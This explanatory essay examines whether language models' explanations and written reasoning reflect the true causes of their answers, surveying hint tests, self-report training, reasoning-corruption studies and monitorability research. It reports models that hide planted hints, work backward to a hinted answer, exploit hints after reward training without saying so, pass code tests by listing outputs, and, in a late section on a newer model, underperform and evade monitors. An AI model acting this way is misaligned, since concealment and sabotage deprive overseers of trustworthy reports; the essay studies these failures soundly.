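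The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers out of the 700 predictions at each stage, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Seeing the question a second time may explain part of the extra confidence, but the increase was still far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy.

Some explanations made people worse at predicting the model's answers. In one case, GPT-4 explained an answer by comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive without being diagnostic, because the detail that caught the reader's attention didn't determine the model's next answer.

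Language models acting as predictors improved much more than the volunteers did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison is rough, because those averages also cover explanations from other models and the predictors could apparently decline to guess. But on the questions that the volunteers also answered, the model and the volunteers agreed only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a predictor model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

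Whether a model explains itself before or after answering can also affect how much the explanation helps predict its other answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small open models answer questions about a passage, and used GPT-5-mini to predict their answers to other questions about it. Explanations given after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. In their earlier study, the two had been about equally useful.

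Hong and Roth also tested explanations generated by a separate program. The program used a mechanical version of the counterfactual test, altering parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer. It then inserted the most influential sentence into a fixed template stating that the model had mainly relied on it. For these small models, the program's explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, well above the gain from the models' own explanations after the answer.

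When another language model rewrote the program's findings as a single fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. The smoother wording was less informative than the clumsy template, which is relevant to the worry about convincing explanations. But the rewriting happened after the model had answered, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers train a model to sound convincing.

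### How a false reason can predict well

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without identifying their true cause. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores income, but its explanations always cite income. People in those postcodes tend to be poorer, so income and postcode point to the same decision in 90 of 100 altered applications. Someone who relied on the explanations would correctly predict those 90 decisions and get the other ten wrong.

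A predictor that relies on the explanation will be right 90 times out of 100. If it would have been right 70 times without the explanation, the gain is 20 points, even though income never affected a decision. A truthful explanation would have produced a gain of 30. Only the ten cases where income and postcode point to different decisions reveal that the explanation is false, and a researcher who happened to leave those out wouldn't find this.

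Mayne and colleagues drew their altered questions from real data, which keeps the questions realistic. But causes that usually occur together in life will usually do so in the test too. To find out whether income affected the model's decision, a researcher has to change the income and keep the postcode the same, even if that produces an unusual applicant.

An accurate explanation can also show no simulatability gain. The gain measures how much a predictor learns from the explanation, which depends partly on what the predictor already knew. If the model refuses a loan because the applicant has no income, a predictor will probably guess the refusal without help, so the explanation adds nothing.

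*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can change with the task and the model. A stronger test would start with a cause that researchers put into the model themselves.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They adapted an earlier method from Jan Betley and colleagues, who had trained models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking risk, and then asked the models to describe those tendencies. Plunkett's team gave the models more precise preferences, expressed as weights like those of the people choosing homes and films.

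The researchers invented 100 characters, mostly by borrowing names from fiction, and gave each a kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between pairs of flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices, without including the weights in the training data.

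The researchers next had the models make new choices for the characters and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute when choosing for a given character. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, and they couldn't use common sense to infer Macbeth's preferences, which had been assigned at random. The original models, which lacked the new preferences, answered the same questions with guesses that were almost unrelated to the fitted weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

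Finally, they trained the models to report weights by giving them the correct answers for half the characters, and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing preferences. The table shows the correlations between reported and fitted weights.

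| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the most important, because the models reported preferences that nobody had described to them and that an outsider couldn't have guessed. The studies of people never ruled out guessing so cleanly. The results for existing preferences are less conclusive, because a model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean can also use it to describe its choice. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale.

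Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people choosing homes, whose correlation was about 0.80. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool the attributes of many characters. The models also described general preferences rather than explaining particular choices. The study tested no other kind of process, so we can't assume that a model trained this way would explain a medical diagnosis more accurately.

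The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also stresses, training a model on Macbeth's choices could have taught it both to prefer low ceilings and a separate fact, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings". The model could then recall that fact without any access to how it makes the choice. Its report would be faithful as long as the fact matched its choices, but would become false if later training changed the choices and not the fact.

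In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models with preferences of this kind. They found that accurate reports could emerge when they continued training a model on choices, without any examples of self-report. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier layers, or stages, of the model's calculation. They suggest that this shift makes the preferences available to the model's existing machinery for producing descriptions. In models that reported accurately, the same internal parts tended to matter for both the choice and the report.

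This counts against the idea that the report comes from an entirely separate stored fact. It also suggests a way to judge a report without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the report depends on the same parts of the model as the decision. But Atkinson and colleagues developed this check using simple preferences they had taught the models, and it may not work as well when a decision has many interacting causes.

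Other internal states seem much harder for models to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal calculations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance, although the models' internal states contained the information needed to answer. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence varied depending on whether its calculations had actually been altered.

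### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should be easier to train it to explain itself than to train another model to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with small open models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model to establish what affected its output, then trained other models and copies of the same model to predict the results.

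In one test, researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to say whether and how the model's answer would change without the hint. In another test, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced part of the model's internal calculation with the matching part from a sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the completion would change.

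The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen, but only after training. The untrained model probably scored so low partly because the task was unfamiliar. It predicted that removing the hint would change the answer for only 8.6% of the questions, but the answer changed for about half of them.

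Saying that a model explains "itself" is imprecise, because training changes the explainer, which then describes the model as it was before training. In a third test, explainers described which kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Two closely related models did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a version nearly nine times larger did worse. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their internal activity was similar to that of the model they were explaining. The advantage may therefore come from internal similarity between the two models.

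A similar model can also take a shortcut in the test with hints by working out its answer with and without the hint, then reporting whether the two differ. Plunkett and colleagues, discussing an earlier study, call this kind of self-simulation a very limited form of introspection. The model would still correctly report whether the hint mattered, which the untrained model did not do.

It is uncertain how far such training carries over. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report low-level signals, such as how active a particular neuron is. When the researchers altered those signals during training, the models' reports came to depend on the signals themselves. The ability carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. To get reliable reports about those parts, a developer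 would have to train the model on them too, and would already need another way to find the right answers.

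## Does the reasoning a language model writes before its answer show how it got there?

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It might write that the squares of these sides add up to 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

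A chain of thought comes before the answer, so unlike an explanation given afterwards, it can be one of the answer's true causes. A model calculates each new word from all the text so far, including its own. When it adds up the three sides, the "13" it wrote earlier is part of its input, like a number that a person jots down halfway through a sum. But the written reasoning can also make no difference, because the question is still in the input and the model may get the answer directly from that.

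### Two routes to an answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe these possibilities as two routes. In the first, the question shapes the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, while in the second, the question shapes the answer directly. They count reasoning as faithful only if the answer comes through the first route, which requires three things.

| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle example could fail it |
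|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. | The model writes only that it will use geometry. |
| Completeness | Once we know the reasoning, the question tells us almost nothing more about the answer. | The working arrives at 30, but the model answers 32 because a note in the question gives that figure. |
| Necessity | Changing the reasoning would change the answer. | The model would answer 30 whatever it wrote. |

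In symbols, P is the question (or prompt), C the chain of thought and A the answer. Sufficiency means that little uncertainty about the answer remains once we know the reasoning, so H(A | C) is low. Completeness means that the question gives almost no extra information about the answer once we know the reasoning, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero. To establish necessity, a researcher has to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer, because reading the text is not enough.

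An example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these conditions aren't enough. Someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. The model copies the line into its working as if it had done the sum, and answers 32 cm. The working could meet all three conditions, since it leads to 32 and the model may have relied on it. But a reader would conclude that the model had added wrongly, when it had copied someone else's mistake.

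Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by showing the reasoning to another model and checking how uncertain it is about the answer. They test the other two conditions by stopping the model from reading either the question or the reasoning while it answers, and measuring how much its probabilities change. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in how the model represents the question and how it represents the reasoning.

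They checked these measures on two models, one that acknowledged misleading hints 89.4% of the time and one that did so 54.3% of the time. The measures of sufficiency and sensitivity ranked the models in the same order as these rates, but the measure based on blocking access to the reasoning ranked them in reverse. This is a weak check, because a useless measure has an even chance of putting two models in the right order.

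### The hint test

Most claims about unfaithful reasoning come from a test in which researchers plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses this version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
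4. Check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

The score is the share of those switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. This is the counterfactual test again, but the researcher planted the cause and so knows what a faithful account should include.

The hint may not have caused every switch, though. A model can give different answers to the same question, so sometimes it would have switched to the hinted option anyway. Suppose a model answers 400 four-option questions. After a hint, it switches to the hinted option in 100 cases and to one of the two remaining options in 20. The hint gave it no reason to choose either of those two, so the 20 switches suggest that about 10 answers would switch to any given option by chance.

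If the model mentions the hint in 45 of the 100 cases, its uncorrected score is 45%. Removing the 10 switches probably due to chance gives 45 out of 90, or 50%. This assumes that the model didn't mention the hint in those 10 cases. It also assumes that the hint didn't draw answers that would otherwise have switched to the other options. If it did, 10 is too low. A safer method is to ask the questions a second time without the hint and count how often the model chooses the hinted option.

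Young does not make this correction. He sets the models to give their most likely response, which should remove much of the randomness, but adding any sentence to a question might change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

### Results since 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whatever was in that place, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Like the shoppers in the stocking study, the models never mentioned position, and they gave detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

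In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Training models to reason may still have helped. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models.

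Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. For the five kinds that consisted of added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and was only weakly related to model size.

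These rates depend on how the reasoning is judged. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint for the figures above. Young also tried a two-stage method. A program first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment, then a panel of three other language models judged the remaining cases.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
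|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree most when the hint is a professor's answer. A model might write, "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself," and then argue for C. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not. If the hint did cause the switch, the stricter judge would be right, because the model mentioned the true cause but implied that it made no difference. Young didn't check either method against human judgments, so we can't tell which is more accurate overall.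 The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the two-stage method, with 98.9%, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge, with 68.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. The higher score doesn't show progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, his grading standard was probably broader, and the model may have changed between the studies.

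Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. In Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found references to the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. A keyword such as "source" or "evaluation" can easily appear by chance in a long chain of thought, so the true gap may be smaller. The models also weren't told to report influences in their answers, so these figures don't show that they were concealing anything.

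We also learn less from the hint test when a model ignores the hints. A LessWrong post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in its prompts "substantially less frequently" than earlier models. A model that ignores such hints may still respond to other influences that nobody has thought to test.

### When the model leaves out the hint

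A chain of thought that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Suppose the professor's remark makes a model more likely to write down points in favour of option C, and these points then lead it to choose C. Both the points and the remark are true causes of the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes hidden information affecting a model's choices in this way as it reasons. Gender may have influenced the evaluators in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring study in the same way.

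Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. When they ran it on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those chains, including one in which they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This test is easy to pass, because one such step is enough even if the hint influenced the answer more.

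Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that doesn't. For example, a researcher could remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the model still chooses the hinted option, the hint must have worked at least partly through that reasoning. They found that even hints the model never mentioned had some of their effect through the written reasoning.

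Another of their arguments is weaker. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 with the professor hint, that chance was close to 90%. They took the increase over a single attempt as evidence that models often omit the hint because space is limited. But a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Someone who asks the question once would still usually get reasoning that doesn't mention the hint.

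A later version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper extends the argument to reasoning models. They are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, but a user who wants to know why the model chose C still isn't told which factor made the difference.

### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can directly test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

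Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers and corrupted one step, such as by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Sometimes the model followed the error to a wrong answer. Otherwise it either corrected the error explicitly or continued as though the error weren't there.

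The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | Accuracy before any interference | Followed the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model was more likely to follow errors on tasks it found harder. Jia and Mu's first comparison was unfair because they changed numbers in the school maths problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks. The model still followed only 6.5% of the errors when they inserted false statements in the maths problems too, but it followed 64.5% when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic.

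If the model recovers the right answer after an error is introduced into its reasoning, the original reasoning may still have influenced its original answer. The question and the earlier steps are still there, and either these or the original reasoning may have been enough to produce the answer. The model may also follow more errors on hard tasks partly because it is less able to recognize them, but what it has written still affects its answer.

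Jia and Mu are less certain whether the model ignores the error or corrects it when it recovers. The share of these cases they classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded their instructions to the judge. The main result doesn't depend on this distinction, because human readers agreed completely about which responses had followed an error.

### Answers settled early

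A model may also settle on its answer before it finishes reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. They also stopped the reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately, and they asked another model whether the text so far contained a final answer.

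On exam questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from the beginning, but the model reading the text couldn't identify an answer until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate with DeepSeek-R1, but there was still some gap between them with GPT-OSS-120B.

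Much of the reasoning text on the easier questions was unnecessary. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80% on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues call the extra text "performative", which may be too strong. A student who immediately suspects that the answer is B can sensibly go through the other options before answering. Her working would be a real check even if it never changed her mind, but it would not show how she arrived at B.

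Some passages do seem to reflect changes in the model's internal state. Models backtracked or wrote that they had suddenly realized something almost only in responses where the probe also showed large shifts. But the researchers couldn't show that the passage and the shift happened at the same time.

### When the model needs to write

If easy questions require little working, a better test is whether models reveal their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing it out. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems they couldn't solve and a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so the models were very unlikely to guess them.

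Some clues stated the answer. Others required the model to work it out, for example by counting the characters in a line of text and adding 4,002. METR measured the difficulty of each clue by checking whether the model could solve it without writing anything first.

METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without written working. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it saw 8 multiplied by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. This response is faithful by METR's standard because it shows the steps, even though the model invented the dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

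METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more open about what they were doing. METR reports that modest attempts to address this, by prompting the models to disguise their reasoning, didn't change the main results.

In the same study, another model tried to detect whether a response had used a clue, given only the problem and the response. It caught 99.3% of the responses that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well when the clue was simple, even though the models often didn't mention those clues. But if only 1 response in 100 used a clue, the detector would wrongly flag about 376 of every 10,000 responses and correctly flag about 99.

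In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot found a similar difference between simple and complex hints in 11 models. When given a simple hint, the models chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than they chose that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points across the models and was largest for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the models chose the hinted answer about as often as they did with no hint. Dhoot takes this as support for the view that unfaithful reasoning mostly occurs on easy tasks. But a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so METR's results are better evidence on that point.

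Whether a task is easy also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared models of different sizes and could generally predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models. As models become more capable, they may need to write out their working for fewer tasks.

### Does this make it an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an adequate explanation unless someone has verified it. They say it should identify all the important causes and how they led to the answer, though it doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

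In one example, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it had worked backward from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents that problems also arise without planted hints. Barez and colleagues describe models that write down a wrong intermediate result and later use the right one without comment. A model might calculate the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then add the correct 13 cm when calculating the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done something it didn't write down.

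They also estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought relied on them as accounts of how a model works, including 14 of 35 medical papers. The estimate is rough because a language model classified the papers. In an earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the overall figure was about 25%, and the figure for papers on autonomous systems was 63%, compared with 38% in the later version.

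Barez and colleagues disagree with METR less than the titles suggest. METR accepts that people shouldn't take chains of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using them to monitor models. METR mainly asks whether a chain of thought can reveal that a model is doing something complicated, such as planning sabotage, while Barez and colleagues ask whether it gives the real reasons for an answer.

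The question Barez and colleagues ask matters more for Arya. Like copying a professor's answer, preferring a male candidate doesn't require a model to write anything down. METR's result about complex clues therefore gives little assurance that a hiring model's reasoning would reveal such a bias.

### What training does to the reasoning

Training affects whether a model uses what it has written. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on expressions of the form a × b − c. Each example gave the expression, then an intermediate step with a × b worked out, then the result. The researchers corrupted some of the numbers in the expressions and intermediate steps.

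When few of the intermediate steps were wrong, the models learned to calculate the result from the step they had just written. Once the errors passed a certain level, they learned to calculate it from the original sum instead. They still wrote the intermediate step, but changing it made almost no difference to the result. The experiment shows how a model can learn to write steps it doesn't use, but these models only did arithmetic, so we can't assume that large models learn in the same way.

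Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which favours reasoning that leads to them but doesn't specifically favour mentioning everything that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues found, according to Young, that when this kind of training made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make that reasoning a less accurate account of how it reached its answer. Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a model writes that it is copying an answer. The model can get a higher reward either by no longer copying or by copying without saying so, and a grader who sees only the text can't tell which it did. If the model learns to copy without saying so, its reasoning will look better, but the developer will have lost the evidence of copying.

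Jia and colleagues try to improve the reasoning without grading it. One of their methods blocks the direct route from question to answer while the model learns from its attempts, so that what it learns has to work through the reasoning it writes. They tested this and related methods on small models in tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as following an unreliable hint in an arithmetic problem, or passing tests of computer code by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the fault. The methods made such shortcuts more visible in the models' reasoning.

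Jia and colleagues also describe work that rewards reasoning when it helps another model predict answers to altered questions. This rewards informative reasoning more directly, but a false reason can still lead to good predictions, as with the bank's model, whose stated reason was income but whose decisions depended on postcode.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. A developer can do this by changing either the description or the behaviour. Changing the behaviour can make a description true from then on, as it did for the shopper who came to choose stockings for their knit, but it can't make an earlier explanation faithful. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with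 users.

Another method leaves the model unchanged. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a second model checks whether the reasoning credits the hint. If it doesn't, the system removes the hint and has the model answer again. The new answer can't depend on the hint, so the system provably gets a perfect score on the hint test if the model always gives the same answer to the same question and the checker never makes a mistake.

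Newer models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* reported that the model's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

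Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than how often it evades monitoring unprompted. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that tests found no sign of Astra hiding messages in seemingly unrelated text. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from updated versions of some alignment tests to Astra's system card, its full safety report.

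Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that monitoring was less effective "across most output token lengths". Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning, compared with Sol's 16.1%, and that it uses a design called recurrent depth, which makes its reasoning less legible. If that design lets the model do more of its calculation before writing each word, the model may rely less on the written reasoning.

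In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI now says the Astra results show the need for ways of checking models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

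## When should a stated reason be believed?

When the director says that she rejected Arya for lack of experience, her colleagues can treat the statement as evidence of what caused the rejection. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often she would give this reason when it was the true cause than when it wasn't. If she would give it equally often either way, her statement shouldn't change what they believe about the cause.

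### How much a reason should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after hearing the reason = odds before × (how often people give it when it is true ÷ how often they give it when it is false)

In an invented set of 200 rejections, lack of experience was a true cause of 100 and the candidate's sex was a true cause of 100. Before the director gives a reason, each therefore has a 50% chance of being a true cause of a given rejection.

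| What the director does | When that factor was a cause | When it wasn't | Chance that it was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites lack of experience | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 90 out of 175 (51%) |
| Admits that sex influenced her | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 20 out of 21 (95%) |
| Says nothing about sex | 80 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 80 out of 179 (45%) |

The respectable reason raises the probability that experience decided the matter only from 50% to 51%, because the director gives it almost automatically. It may still be true. If Arya had never done similar work, the colleagues might already be nearly certain of this from her CV, and the director's statement would add almost nothing.

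A director's admission that a candidate's sex influenced her choice is much stronger evidence about her reasons than her silence on the subject, since hardly any director would admit this if it weren't true. Her colleagues can learn little from her silence, because she usually says nothing about sex even when it did influence her. A company therefore can't conclude that its managers are fair just because none of them has admitted bias.

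The 95% figure depends on the starting odds and on how rare false admissions are. If sex influenced only 10% of rejections, an admission would raise the probability to 69%. If the odds were even, but a workshop on bias had led managers to confess wrongly in 10 of every 100 cases where sex had no influence, an admission would raise the probability only to 67%. People do sometimes overstate an influence, as some students in the detergent study apparently did.

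Nobody knows these rates for an ordinary director. Researchers can estimate them only when they know the true cause, and they need both rates. In the hint test, for example, a model's statements that it relied on a hint would be worthless as evidence if they appeared just as often when the hint made no difference.

### Can a reader see which reasoning mattered?

The wording of a reason may not show whether it is the true cause of a choice. In the choice blindness experiments, raters found no difference between people's explanations for real and swapped choices. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asking whether a reader can pick out the steps of written reasoning that affected the answer.

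In one geometry problem, a model twice stopped to check itself. It first wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and later that it might have the wrong coordinates for point A. Only the second remark changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, though the two look equally important. It led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues obtained these figures by making the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and measuring the share of continuations that reached the same final answer. They classed a step as important if they were confident that it changed this share by more than ten percentage points. In the solutions used for their main test, which came from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps were important.

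The readers were other language models. Without special training, even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues then trained the readers on examples and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each reader rated most important. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of these steps did matter, close to the maximum possible given the noise, but in correct ones only 8% to 16% did, out of a possible 72% or so.

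The readers may have done well on wrong solutions partly because Qwen often seemed to invent a wrong answer at the end, which is an easy clue. The study also didn't test people. And a step can count as unimportant even if the answer depends on it. For example, if the model would do a necessary sum however it continued, writing the sum down doesn't change how likely it is to reach that answer. A reader who picks out that step may have understood the solution without finding what changed the outcome.

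Hong and Roth tested whether people could predict GPT-4's answers better after seeing its explanations. The explanations raised the volunteers' confidence far more than their accuracy. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the next question. When the next question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they often had to guess. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on questions with added background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% on questions written by GPT-3.5. There were only 100 predictions of each kind, so these differences amount to a few answers.

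### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies, one led by Shramay Palta and the other by Shutong Fan, in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answers were wrong. It warns that this may make errors harder to notice. But someone can find an explanation persuasive and still not act on it. Hong and Roth's study doesn't show whether people act on persuasive explanations, because its volunteers predicted the model's answers and didn't have to decide whether to rely on them.

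An experiment on reliance has to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. For example, explanations might raise acceptance of a model's right answers from 60% to 80% and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accept | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions, if 90% of the model's answers are right | 60% | 76% |
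| Correct decisions, if 50% of the model's answers are right | 60% | 60% |

The explanations make people agree with the model more, which is the only reason they seem to help a lot when the model is usually right. People are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and they accept more of its mistakes.

### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

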